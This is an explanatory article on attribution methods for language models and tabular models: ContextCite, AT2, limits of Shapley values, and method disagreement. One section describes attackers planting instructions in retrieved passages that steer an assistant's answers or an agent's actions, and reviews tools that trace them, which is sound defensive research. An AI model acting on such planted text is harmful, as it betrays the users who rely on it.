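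The output is long too. The model produces it one token at a time, and each token's probability depends on everything before it. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these probabilities, so a 20-token answer in which each token had a probability of 90% would have a probability of 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. To measure the effect of a passage, an analyst removes it, keeps the original answer fixed and recalculates that answer's probability. To explain one statement in a long answer, the analyst multiplies only the probabilities of that statement's tokens and leaves the earlier part of the answer in place.

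### ContextCite

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) defined the task of context attribution and proposed a method similar to LIME. The method splits the context into sentences and creates shortened versions by removing each sentence with probability 1/2. It runs the model on each version and records the probability of the original answer. It then converts these probabilities to log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), because a linear model can predict values outside the 0 to 1 range of a probability. Finally, it fits a lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that sets many of the weights to zero, and uses the weights as the attributions.

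Suppose a customer asks a bank's assistant what the late payment fee is, and it answers "£12". The context has three passages: the fee list (A), a help page about late payments (B) and the branch's opening hours (C).

| Passages supplied | Probability of "£12" | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 88% | 2 |
| A, C | 73% | 1 |
| B, C | 12% | −2 |
| A | 73% | 1 |
| B | 12% | −2 |
| C | 5% | −3 |

These results fit the formula

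log odds = −3 + 4A + 1B + 0C

where each letter equals 1 if the passage is present and 0 if it is missing. The fee list gets an attribution of 4, the help page 1 and the opening hours 0. Real results never fit so neatly, and the penalty also makes the weights a little smaller.

Three passages have only eight possible combinations, but 98 sentences have 2⁹⁸. Cohen-Wang and colleagues needed only 32 runs to explain an answer based on 98 sentences. This works because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, so most of the weights are close to zero.

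Removing random sets also avoids a weakness of leave-one-out, which is feature ablation applied to one passage at a time. Suppose the help page also states the £12 fee, so either passage is enough. The log odds are 2 with A, B or both, and −3 with neither. Leave-one-out gives both passages a score of zero. Random removal sometimes takes out both, so the best linear fit gives each a score of 2.5. The fit is no longer exact, though, and predicts log odds of 3.25 instead of 2 when both passages are present.

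An analyst can check the attributions by removing new random sets of parts of the context and comparing the predicted effects with the actual ones. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, did this with Llama 3 8B on three datasets. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.87 to 0.97 for ContextCite and 0.76 to 0.88 for a fast approximation of leave-one-out. They note that this test favours ContextCite, which learns its weights from the same kind of removal.

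### Cheaper methods

A company can make 32 extra runs to investigate a complaint, but perhaps not for every answer a busy service produces. *AttriBoT* (2024), the fast approximation in that comparison, can use a smaller model to discard unpromising passages before the full model scores the rest, which is faster but loses some accuracy. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (Pan, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) uses the results so far to choose which passages to keep in the next run, instead of choosing at random. This reduced the number of runs by up to 30% with no loss of quality. The method needs only the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so a company that rents a model over the internet can also use it if the supplier returns those probabilities.

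Using attention for attribution takes less extra computation because the model already calculates it. For each new token, the model gives every earlier token a weight, which controls how much information it takes from that token. Many components, called attention heads, do this in parallel. Averaging the weights over all heads gives good attributions for some models and poor ones for others. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) therefore learned how much to rely on each head. Their method, AT2, takes 2,000 training examples, removes random parts of each one 32 times, and finds the combination of heads that best predicts how the removals affect the model's output.

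Training AT2 takes about 64,000 runs of the model. AT2 can then attribute a new answer in less than half the time of a single run, about as accurately as methods that remove text many times for each answer. Compared with a method that uses 32 runs per answer, AT2 takes less total computation after about 2,000 answers. Training on a general set of instructions worked about as well as training on the task itself, so a company may not have to retrain AT2 for each use. Shortening the context to the highest-scoring passages and having the model answer again improved its answers to questions that required facts from two passages.

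Gradients also take little compute, but *TracLLM* (2025) describes them as very noisy, and AT2 consistently outperformed them. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) present a more elaborate gradient method with an error guarantee. They assign each token a number between 0 (fully present) and 1 (removed) and approximate the model's output by a Taylor series in these numbers. One gradient calculation gives the linear terms for all tokens. The method estimates the higher-order terms from how the gradient changes in random directions. It then removes the few tokens with the most uncertain estimates, one at a time, to measure their effects directly.

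The number of calls to the model grows in proportion to √log(1/ε)/ε, where ε is the error allowed. Halving the allowed error slightly more than doubles the number of calls, but a longer prompt does not require more of them. Each call takes more compute than an ordinary run. The guarantee also requires the higher-order terms to shrink quickly, and tests on Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, were consistent with this. The method estimates leave-one-out scores, so it would still give a score of zero to both passages that state the £12 fee.

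### A source can support an answer without causing it

Many assistants write citations into their answers. The model generates each citation as text, naming a source that is supposed to support the statement, but nobody has measured whether that source affected the answer. A context attribution measures this effect, but a high score doesn't mean that the source supports the statement. Suppose the bank's fee list reads "£12, or £25 from the second late payment", and the assistant tells a customer that the first late payment costs £25. The fee list caused this answer but doesn't support it. A search for supporting sources would therefore find nothing, while ContextCite would identify the sentence that the model misread.

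A passage can support an answer and still score close to zero if the model learned the fact in training. For example, removing a passage that states that Paris is the capital of France changes almost nothing if the model would have given that answer anyway.

Trinh and colleagues tested how much such prior knowledge affects attributions. They asked three models the same questions before and after training them further on a set of cybersecurity documents. Each question came with the same six passages, three from those documents and three from documents held back from the training. Four attribution methods ranked the passages each time. Agreement between the before and after rankings was only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical rankings. The researchers also tried to infer from the scores which passages a model had already learned, but they were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

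ContextCite is supposed to give a passage a low score when the model would have written the same answer without it, so a relevant passage can still score low. A company that automatically hid low-scoring passages could hide the evidence a user needs to check the answer.

*From Attribution to Abstention* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compares measured attributions with citations written by the model. Two models summarised radiology reports and conversations between doctors and patients, and Claude Opus 4.6 judged which source sentences supported each statement in the summaries. Their method, ClinTrace, links each statement to the source sentences that received the most attention. The table gives F1 scores, which reach 100 when a method identifies all the supporting sentences and no others.

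| Method | Qwen3-8B: radiology | Qwen3-8B: dialogue | HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B: radiology | HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B: dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClinTrace | 92 | 88 | 97 | 94 |
| Citations written by the model | 29 | 34 | 33 | 42 |
| Random choice | 27 | 31 | 28 | 30 |

The models' own citations were barely better than random ones. Both models are small, so this is weak evidence about the citations of leading systems. The test also measured only whether sentences supported the summaries, so it doesn't show that removing the sentences ClinTrace found would have changed the summaries.

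### Flagging unsupported answers

If the context sentences that led a model to make a statement do not support it, the statement is more likely to be wrong. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used this idea to help Llama-3-8B check its own answers to 1,000 questions from each of two datasets. They gave the model only the sentences that ContextCite ranked highest and asked whether the answer followed from them. The model distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better than it did with the whole context.

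ClinTrace uses attention to look for unsupported statements without running the model again. For each token in a summary, it averages the attention over all heads, adds it up within each source sentence and records the largest total. A statement's groundedness score is usually the average of its tokens' totals. For example, a three-token statement with totals of 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 would score 0.02. A low score means attention was spread thinly over the source.

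About 38% of the statements in both models' summaries were at least partly unsupported. The next table gives the AUC of two signals for identifying these unsupported statements, where 0.5 is chance.

| Signal | HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness score | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Similarity in meaning to the closest source sentence | 0.76 | 0.70 |

The similarity measure requires no attributions, yet it did about as well as groundedness for one model and clearly better for the other. The comparison favours groundedness, because Yan and colleagues chose the best way of combining the token scores for each model after seeing the results. For Qwen3-8B they used the maximum, as the average did hardly better than chance. They suggest that HuatuoGPT's medical training made its attention more informative, but the two models also differ in other ways.

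Withholding the 20% of HuatuoGPT's statements with the lowest scores raised the supported share from 61.7% of all statements to 72.6% of those remaining. For every 1,000 statements, a clinician would review the 200 withheld, of which about 164 would be unsupported. About 219 of the 383 unsupported statements would still remain in the summaries. Even when ClinTrace identified the right source sentences, 37% of HuatuoGPT's statements were not fully supported.

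*Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (2026) looks for a different pattern, in which unsupported fragments of an answer tend to draw more on what the model has just written, and supported ones more on the supplied documents. The researchers train a language model to recognise the difference. Any such detector may also flag true statements that the answering model knows from training. Those flags would still be useful to a bank that wants every answer to come from its own documents, but they might be needless warnings for users of a general assistant.

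### Tracing an unexpected answer or action

Outsiders can plant misleading text in a web page or document that an assistant later retrieves. After someone notices a suspicious answer, attributions can help the operator find and remove the text responsible. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested two types of planted instruction, ContextCite ranked the instruction as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

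*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) introduces a faster method for long contexts. Plain attention works poorly when several planted passages push the model towards the same answer, because the attention is divided among them. AttnTrace therefore scores many random subsets of the passages, so that the attention is divided among fewer planted ones each time. Within each passage, it counts only the tokens with the most attention, since most of the others add noise.

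In a typical test, five of the 50 retrieved passages were planted, and each method flagged the five passages it ranked as most suspicious. On one dataset, 95% of the passages AttnTrace flagged were planted, compared with 80% for the earlier method TracLLM. AttnTrace took about 10 seconds per answer, and TracLLM took more than 100. An operator who can't access the attention weights of a model hosted by another company can run the trace on an open model instead. Citations written by the model are less suitable for finding planted passages because the planted text can also mislead the model into citing the wrong source, as *TracLLM* notes.

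These methods start from an answer that someone already suspects and, like EnsembleSHAP, they don't show whether an attack took place.

Some language models act as agents and use tools to send messages or make payments. *AttriGuard* (2026) attributes each action an agent proposes either to the user's request or to outside text. It checks whether the request would still justify the action if outside text could supply facts but not steer the agent. Influence alone does not show whether the user authorised an action. In 24 matched cases, *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) took a detail needed for an authorised action out of the user's request and put it in a legitimate tool's result. This made the action look more like an attack in every case.

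### Citations for figures

Users may also want to know how a chatbot calculated a figure. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that analyses visits to a website and links each figure to a record of its calculation. In one example, it reports that 31.3% of users abandon their purchase between the shopping cart and the checkout. A panel beside the figure shows that the software selected mobile visitors from South Africa, found that 67.3% put an item in the cart and 36.0% reached the checkout, and subtracted the second figure from the first. The 31.3% is therefore a share of all the selected visitors, and about 47% of those who put an item in the cart left before the checkout.

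These citations differ from both kinds described above. The model chooses which record to cite, but the record comes from the software that performed the calculation, so a user can check the steps.

In two experiments with 90 people each, the researchers compared citations with the program code behind the figures and with no explanation. Participants rated the accuracy of ten claims from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). All ten were correct in the first experiment, and four were wrong in the second.

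| Average rating | No explanation | Code | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, correct claims | 0.93 | 2.44 | 2.55 |
| Experiment 2, correct claims | 1.11 | 2.40 | 2.79 |
| Experiment 2, incorrect claims | 1.63 | 0.03 | −2.17 |

For correct claims, citations and code both raised the ratings, and the difference between them could be due to chance. Experiment 1, like the study of strep throat screening, included only correct claims, so it could not show whether citations help people judge accuracy. In Experiment 2, 40% of the chatbot's claims were wrong, and people with citations rated those claims much lower than the other two groups did. They also considered the chatbot less reliable overall than people with code did (0.77 against 1.80), which was reasonable given how often it was wrong.

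However, the citations in experiment 2 came with a fact-check that marked wrong claims, and the part of the calculation they conflicted with, in red. It marked all four errors and no correct claims. The experiment doesn't show whether people would have found the errors from the calculation alone, or whether they would have trusted a wrong claim that the fact-check missed. Law and colleagues also note that they measured ratings, not decisions.

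### Letting people choose the units

The designer of a text explanation has to choose how much text each score should cover. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng et al., 2025) lets the user decide. In the paper's example, a language model advises against a restaurant for a customer who loves steak but won't eat raw meat. Scores for whole sentences showed that two sentences mattered most, one about the restaurant's steak tartare and one about the customer's taste. The user couldn't tell from these scores whether the model had noticed that tartare was the only dish, so they scored phrases such as "signature and only dish" separately. These phrases received high scores.

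CafGa estimates Shapley values for the chosen groups of words. For each altered prompt, it collects ten responses and counts how many pass a simple test, such as containing the word "no". This reduces the free-text responses to one number, but with 20 groups, the standard settings allow up to 2,088 altered prompts, or almost 21,000 responses. The interactive version uses fewer prompts to keep the wait short.

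A user could choose groups that merely confirm a suspicion. To guard against this, CafGa removes the highest-scoring groups first and measures how quickly the model's answer changes, then repeats the test in reverse by adding them to an empty text. In the restaurant example, the fidelity score from these tests rose from 0.77 for whole sentences to 0.96 for the user's own groups.

Boyle and colleagues had ten people create explanations with CafGa. Four other people, all with machine-learning experience, then compared ten of these explanations with those of two automatic methods. They preferred the human-made version 64% of the time, against 28% and 8% for the automatic methods. However, they made only about 40 choices, and they rated helpfulness without having to predict the model's answers or find its mistakes. The six creators with machine-learning experience gave CafGa an average of 5.0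 out of 7 for ease of use, but the four novices gave it 3.0. Choosing useful groups takes time and some understanding of the method, so the approach suits a developer investigating a few answers better than a customer who wants a quick explanation.

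## What can one score per feature not say about a model?

Two models can have the same feature attributions but respond differently when an input changes. For example, one model might multiply its two inputs and another might average them. Both return 0 for the baseline (0, 0) and 1 for the input (1, 1), and Shapley values and integrated gradients both assign 0.5 to each input in either model. But changing one input from 1 to 0 lowers the product to 0 and the average to 0.5.

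| | Multiplying model | Averaging model |
|---|---|---|
| Attributions at (1, 1) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Output at (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Output at (0, 1) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Output at (2, 1) | 2 | 1.5 |

If the first input dropped to 0, the output would fall by 0.5 in the averaging model and by 1 in the multiplying model. The input's attribution is 0.5 in both, so someone who saw only the attributions couldn't tell how far the output would fall, and might expect 0.5 in either case. The attributions are still correct for both models, because they divide the difference from the baseline as the Shapley formula requires.

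One score per feature leaves more of a model undetermined as the number of features grows. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) point out in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* that, for a model with d features, the Shapley values for one case provide d equations, while the averages in the Shapley formula include 2ᵈ − 1 unknowns. With 20 features, there are 20 equations for more than a million unknowns, so a great many models fit any given list of scores.

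### The impossibility theorem

Different models can share the same attributions, because every summary leaves something out. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in PNAS in 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved the stronger result that two models can share an attribution and differ in exactly the respect that the user wants to know about.

The theorem covers attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Some later papers misstate the theorem. For example, *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold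 and Rhoads, 2026) describes it as a proof that no method can be both complete and linear.

The user in the theorem wants to know how the output changes when one feature moves within a small range around its present value. Bilodeau and colleagues make two assumptions:

- The baseline includes some values of the feature outside that range.
- The class of possible models is rich. For any behaviour inside the range, it contains models that behave that way there and follow connected straight lines elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

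The idea of the proof is easiest to see in a model with one feature. Suppose three lenders score applicants on income alone, with a baseline income of 20. An applicant who earns 50 wants to know how a small rise in income would change their score with each lender.

| | Score at 20 | Score at 45 | Score at 50 | Score at 55 | Attribution of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender A | 300 | 390 | 400 | 410 | +100 |
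| Lender B | 300 | 410 | 400 | 390 | +100 |
| Lender C | 500 | 390 | 400 | 410 | −100 |

Lenders A and B would report the same attribution, although a rise in income helps the applicant with one and hurts with the other. Lenders A and C treat incomes near 50 identically but would report opposite attributions. By completeness, the attribution must equal the score at 50 minus the score at 20, so changing the score at 20 can produce any attribution without changing the model near the applicant's income. Linearity extends this argument to models with more features, because adding features that the model ignores doesn't change income's attribution.

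Suppose the applicant adopts a rule for reading attributions, such as "a positive score means that more income would help". Bilodeau and colleagues take the rule's lowest chance of being right among all models where more income would help, and its lowest chance among all models where it would not. They prove that these two chances cannot add up to more than 1. By this measure the rule is no better than guessing, since a coin flip achieves 0.5 and 0.5, and always answering yes achieves 1 and 0. Lenders A and B show why the limit holds. If the rule answers yes to "+100" with probability p, it is right about A with probability p and about B with probability 1 − p, which add up to 1.

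This statement is about the worst case. A rule could be right about nearly every model that lenders actually train and still fail this standard, so the statement does not imply that attributions mislead people half the time.

Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at averages. They consider a family of models that includes f(x) = ax² − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. Suppose the baseline values of x average 0 and their squares average 0.6. At x = 1, the slope is 2a − 1 and the attribution is 0.4a − 1. If a is 1, the output rises with x although the attribution is negative. The slope and the attribution have opposite signs whenever a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30% of the time.

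They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded whether raising it increased the output more than lowering it. SHAP and integrated gradients predicted this little better than chance in almost all cases, and did about as badly at identifying which features the output was sensitive to. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images.

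The test suits gradients and LIME because it concerns small changes, and those methods describe how the model behaves near the case being explained. SHAP and integrated gradients measure the difference from a baseline that may be far away. The image test also treated each pixel as a feature, and few people would try to interpret pixels one by one. But users do look to SHAP for the effect of changing a feature, as when a refused applicant wants to know whether a higher income would help.

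### Simple models and direct questions

The theorem concerns rich classes of models. Suppose the applicant knows that the lender's model is linear and receives an attribution of −60 for a debt ratio 20 points above the baseline. The applicant can then calculate that each additional point lowers the model's output by 3, for every applicant.

Günther and colleagues investigated how simple a model must be for explanations of its predictions to be informative. They call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of models that could have produced the prediction, where complexity means the ability to fit random labels. SHAP values are informative for a decision tree of limited depth but not for one of unlimited depth. The values for one case depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with the case. A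 deep enough tree can confine those inputs to tiny regions and produce any outputs elsewhere, so the scores give no useful information about its predictions for other people.

No real tree has unlimited depth, so the negative result describes an extreme. The positive result is also modest, because any reduction in complexity counts, however small. Günther and colleagues nevertheless find it hard to imagine explanations of this kind, in their current form, being appropriate under Article 86 of the EU AI Act. They judge an explanation by what it reveals about a model's behaviour on other cases. But Article 86 requires an explanation of the main elements of a single decision, and an attribution might help explain those without revealing much about the rest of the model.

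Someone with a specific question and access to the model can answer it by running the model. Most applicants don't have that access, but an engineer at the lender does. To find out how another 5,000 of income would change the loan applicant's score, the engineer can raise the income from 35,000 to 40,000 and run the model again. Broader questions take more runs. Bilodeau and colleagues consider a check on whether a change of up to 5% in ten features can move the output by more than 1%. If the output never changes faster than the inputs, about 20,000 runs at random points would detect more than 90% of such sensitivities and raise no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together.

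### When the deciding feature scores zero

With interventional removal, a feature the model never uses gets a Shapley value of zero, but so may a feature that decides the output. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two yes-or-no features and four equally common inputs.

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
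| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

For the input (1, 1), x₁ = 1 guarantees an output of 1, whatever x₂ is. But the Shapley value of x₁ is 0 and that of x₂ is 0.25. The average output is 0.75. If x₁ is fixed first, the expected output rises from 0.75 to 1. If x₂ is fixed first, the expected output rises to 1.25, and fixing x₁ then lowers it to 1. The Shapley value of x₁ is the average of its two effects, +0.25 and −0.25, which cancel.

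Huang and Marques-Silva call a feature relevant if it belongs to some smallest possible set of features that guarantees the prediction. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) includes cases where Shapley values rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such cases exist for functions with any number of yes-or-no inputs, but doesn't establish how common they are. Létoffé and colleagues add examples in which the output varies smoothly, so the problem isn't confined to models whose output jumps between values.

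A defender can answer that Shapley values measure something else. Knowing that x₂ is 1 raises the expected output for a random case, and 0.25 is the correct share of the difference from the average to assign to x₂. The mistake is to read the score as showing which feature guarantees the output. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers made a similar mistake, taking Shapley values close to zero as a sign that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

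Létoffé and colleagues propose keeping the Shapley formula but changing v, so that v(S) is 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the example, v is 1 for {x₁} and for both features together, and 0 for the other sets, so x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores 0. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) offers another correction that gives every irrelevant feature a score of zero and every relevant feature a positive score.

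The new scores leave out information that other users need. A change in any one of the refused loan applicant's three features could have led to approval, so only all three together guarantee the refusal, and each scores ⅓. A lender could not use these equal scores to rank its reasons. The scores also have no sign, so they don't show whether a feature helped or hurt.

Checking whether a set of features guarantees a prediction is also hard for complex models, so the researchers' software, nuSHAP, checks only a sample of inputs for them. The researchers compared nuSHAP's rankings with SHAP's on eleven datasets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top three features. The average overlap was 0.84 on a small dataset of flowers, but close to 0 on images of handwritten digits. The two methods measure different things, but the comparison can't show which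 is more helpful to people.

### Methods that disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who explained models at work. Twenty-two almost always used more than one attribution method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results conflicted. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign, but not about the exact scores.

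The researchers turned these concerns into measures. Suppose one method scores the loan applicant's debt ratio at −60, years in the job at −30 and income at −20, while another scores them at −55, +10 and −35. Both methods have the same top three features, so feature agreement is 100%. Only the debt ratio has the same rank by size in both, so rank agreement is one third. Debt ratio and income have the same sign in both, so sign agreement is two thirds.

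Krishna and colleagues applied six methods to models for tables, news articles and photographs. Agreement depended heavily on the number and type of features.

| Comparison | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Most pairs of methods, 11 top words in news articles | Rank agreement | Below 0.1 |
| LIME and KernelSHAP, segments of photographs | Feature agreement | 0.95 |
| LIME and KernelSHAP, segments of photographs | Rank correlation | 0.90 |
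| Integrated gradients and averaged gradients, single pixels | Rank correlation | 0.001 |

They also showed people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which one they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

Some of this disagreement is harmless. Sarpong and Commey argue that a conflict is informative only when the methods share a baseline, a way of removing features and, where relevant, a path from baseline to input. A gradient and a Shapley value measure different quantities, so they need not match. Sarpong and Commey advise analysts to check first that both methods explain the same output and use the same features, and then to compare the other choices.

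This advice does not help a lender that has to pick one list. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compared SHAP and LIME on a credit risk model. The two methods' overall top ten lists shared eight features, but their rankings of those eight were only weakly correlated (a rank correlation of 0.43, which could be due to chance). LIME's top feature, home ownership, came eleventh in SHAP's list. A system that passes on only the top four features, like the one in the paper, could therefore produce quite different explanations depending on the method.

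*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) suggests training models so that different attribution methods agree about them, with the developer controlling how much disagreement remains. This would spare analysts some confusion but would not let them answer more questions with the scores, since Shapley values and integrated gradients already agree perfectly about the multiplying and averaging models.

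### Equally good models with different attributions

Attributions can also change when a developer retrains a model on the same data. If two features are correlated, a model can predict about equally well by relying on either, and randomness in training may determine which one it uses. In an example from Caraker and colleagues, income and the debt ratio are strongly correlated, and over 20 retrainings SHAP could rank each first about half the time. The researchers found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

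They proved that no ranking can avoid the problem, and checked the proof with the software Lean. Suppose that two equally good models rely on the two features in opposite orders. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to change between them, so it isn't stable. A ranking that stays the same is wrong about one of the models. The only other option is to declare a tie, which makes the ranking incomplete.

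Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the importance scores of at least 25 retrained models, which reduced reversals to below 1%. The average may help a scientist who wants to know which features carry information about an outcome. A lender can't use it as the reason for a refusal, because only one of those models made the decision. If that model relied on income, income is the correct reason, even if another training run would have produced a model that relied on a different feature.

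Switching to a different type of model, like retraining, can change the attributions. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared different types of model that made the same predictions and found that their SHAP attributions could still differ substantially. A replacement model may therefore give customers different reasons than the old one, even if its predictions match.

### Maps that ignore the model

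An attribution should at least depend on the model it explains. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on image networks in two ways. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the attribution maps before and after. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, so that the networks could only memorise the images, and compared their maps with those of normally trained networks.

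Plain gradients changed considerably in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes gradients back through the network, produced almost the same maps after the weights were randomized. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without a trained model. A person could find such a map convincing because it outlines the bird in the picture, even if the network has lost everything it learned about birds.

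Integrated gradients maps still showed the outline of the bird after several layers were randomized, partly because the method multiplies gradients by pixel values. But the signs of the scores changed almost at once, and the correlation between the signed maps fell to about zero, a change that isn't visible in the absolute values alone.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that the results of these tests depend on the task. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed the tests.

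Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) raised a more basic problem with the test in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Maps score well if they change, so a useless map of random dots, which changes every time, gets an excellent score. They also noted that randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, the grass has no effect on the output before or after randomisation, and a faithful map should leave it blank both times. In a separate test that covered parts of the image and measured the change in the output, guided backpropagation clearly did better than several gradient methods that pass the randomisation test.

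A map that stays the same after randomisation needs further investigation, but a change does not prove that the map is useful. The tests can still rule out a method that produces the same map whatever the network has learned.

### Do constant errors cancel in monitoring?

These limits can affect explanations to users more than monitoring. A monitoring system compares a measure with its own past values, so a constant error should cancel out. Suppose a method always overstates the importance of income by 15 points. If the true figure rises from 20 to 50, the measured one rises from 35 to 65, and the change is 30 either way. A refused applicant sees only one explanation, so they can't remove an error by comparison. If the method wrongly changed the applicant's attribution for income from −20 to −65, income would replace the debt ratio, at −60, as the main reason given for the refusal.

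The impossibility theorem matters less for monitoring than for advising an applicant. A monitor only has to detect that something has changed, while advice requires predicting what would happen if, for example, the applicant earned more.

The argument fails when the error depends on the data. For example, a model might return the larger of two features, x₁ and x₂, with a baseline of (0, 0). Both features equal 1 in every case during the reference period, and then a fault sets x₂ to 0.

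| | Ablation: x₁ | Ablation: x₂ | Shapley: x₁ | Shapley: x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference period, input (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After the fault, input (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Change | +1 | 0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

After the fault, x₂ can no longer substitute for x₁, so the ablation score of x₁ jumps, while the score of x₂, the broken feature, does not change. The alarm therefore goes off for x₁, and the engineer checks the wrong feature. The Shapley value of x₂ would fall.

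Changes to the model or its inputs can also distort the comparison. For example, retraining can swap the attributions of correlated features. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested the effect of replacing exact ages with age bands. In up to 94% of cases, SHAP attributions changed considerably while the predicted class stayed the same. The ranking of the features hardly changed, so Amazon's ranking measure would probably not have triggered an alert, while a measure based on the size of attributions probably would have.

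A model can also change without changing its attributions. Suppose a company replaces the averaging model with the multiplying one, and every live case is (1, 1). The predictions and attributions stay the same. The difference appears only when an input goes missing and the output falls to 0 instead of 0.5. Cases such as (1, 0) in the live data would reveal the switch, because x₁ scores 0.5 in the averaging model and 0 in the multiplying one.

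Attribution errors don't always matter more when explaining a single prediction. In the loan example, the debt ratio leads the next reason by 30 points, so an error of less than 30 points in any one score could not change the main reason. An engineer looking for shortcuts in a model needs an attribution only as a hint, since they can test it by changing the input.

The lender's interests add to the difficulty for a refused applicant. *explainable ai works but only when we dont need it* (2023), a blog post, recounts an argument that separates cooperative settings, where everyone wants an accurate explanation, from adversarial ones. A lender may not want to reveal how an applicant could get a better score. A developer can also make a model's attributions look innocent, as Günther and colleagues note. An engineer who monitors their own company's model usually has no reason to manipulate its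 attributions.

### Interaction scores

One remedy is to report more than one number per feature. For two features, an interaction score measures how far their joint effect exceeds the sum of their separate effects:

interaction = v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅)

The interaction score is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for the multiplying model and 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 0 for the averaging model, so it distinguishes two models that have the same ordinary attributions. An engineer would learn that if the multiplying model loses one input, the other no longer contributes to the output.

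The number of feature pairs grows quickly as features are added. Ten features form 45 pairs, and the 333 features in the kidney disease dataset form 55,278. Sampling methods would take years of processor time to score that many. Few people could read all the scores, and a notice that lists four reasons has no room for them. Measuring effects that involve three or more features requires even more scores, up to one for every set of features.

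Even a complete set of interaction scores describes only how the model behaves when each feature is set to either its baseline value or its actual value. For example, x₁ × x₂ and x₁² × x₂ return the same output whenever both inputs are 0 or 1, so with a baseline of (0, 0), they have identical scores at (1, 1). But at (0.5, 1), the first returns 0.5 and the second returns 0.25.

### Models that people can read

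Another remedy is to use a model that needs no separate explanation, such as a generalised additive model, which adds up one curve per feature. The loan score is a simple case in which each curve is a straight line. An interventional SHAP value is then the height of the feature's curve at the applicant's value minus the curve's average height. If the lender publishes the whole curve, the applicant can also see how any change in that feature would affect the score. Lenders A and B would then be easy to tell apart. Günther and colleagues report that Rudin called in 2019 for people to stop explaining complex models after the fact, arguing that the explanations can mislead and are often wrong.

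An additive model can't represent interactions between features. If all four combinations of 0 and 1 are equally common, the best additive approximation to x₁ × x₂ (in squared error) is −0.25 + 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, which is off by 0.25 in every case. Adding a term for the pair removes the error, but the reader then has to interpret a surface as well as two curves, and the number of possible pairs still grows with the number of features. Krishna and colleagues note that complex models are often more accurate than simple ones. How much accuracy a lender would lose by using an additive model depends on how strongly the features in its data interact. The lender can measure the loss by training both an additive model and a more complex one and comparing their errors on new cases.

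Readable models do not solve the problem of correlated features. In Caraker and colleagues' analysis, a lasso gives all the weight to one of two correlated, interchangeable features. The resulting formula is easy to read, but another training run might produce one with the other feature instead.

Günther and colleagues suggest that a company that keeps a complex model guarantee more than the gradient at a single point. It could state that the gradient changes by no more than a set amount within a given distance of the applicant's values. They prove that such a statement makes gradient explanations informative if the model's gradients are bounded. For Lender A's applicant, the company could guarantee that each extra thousand of income adds about 2 points anywhere between 45 and 55. It would have to verify this over the whole range, which is easy for one feature but takes a lot of computation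 when many can change together. The applicant would have to trust the company or rely on an auditor with access to the model.
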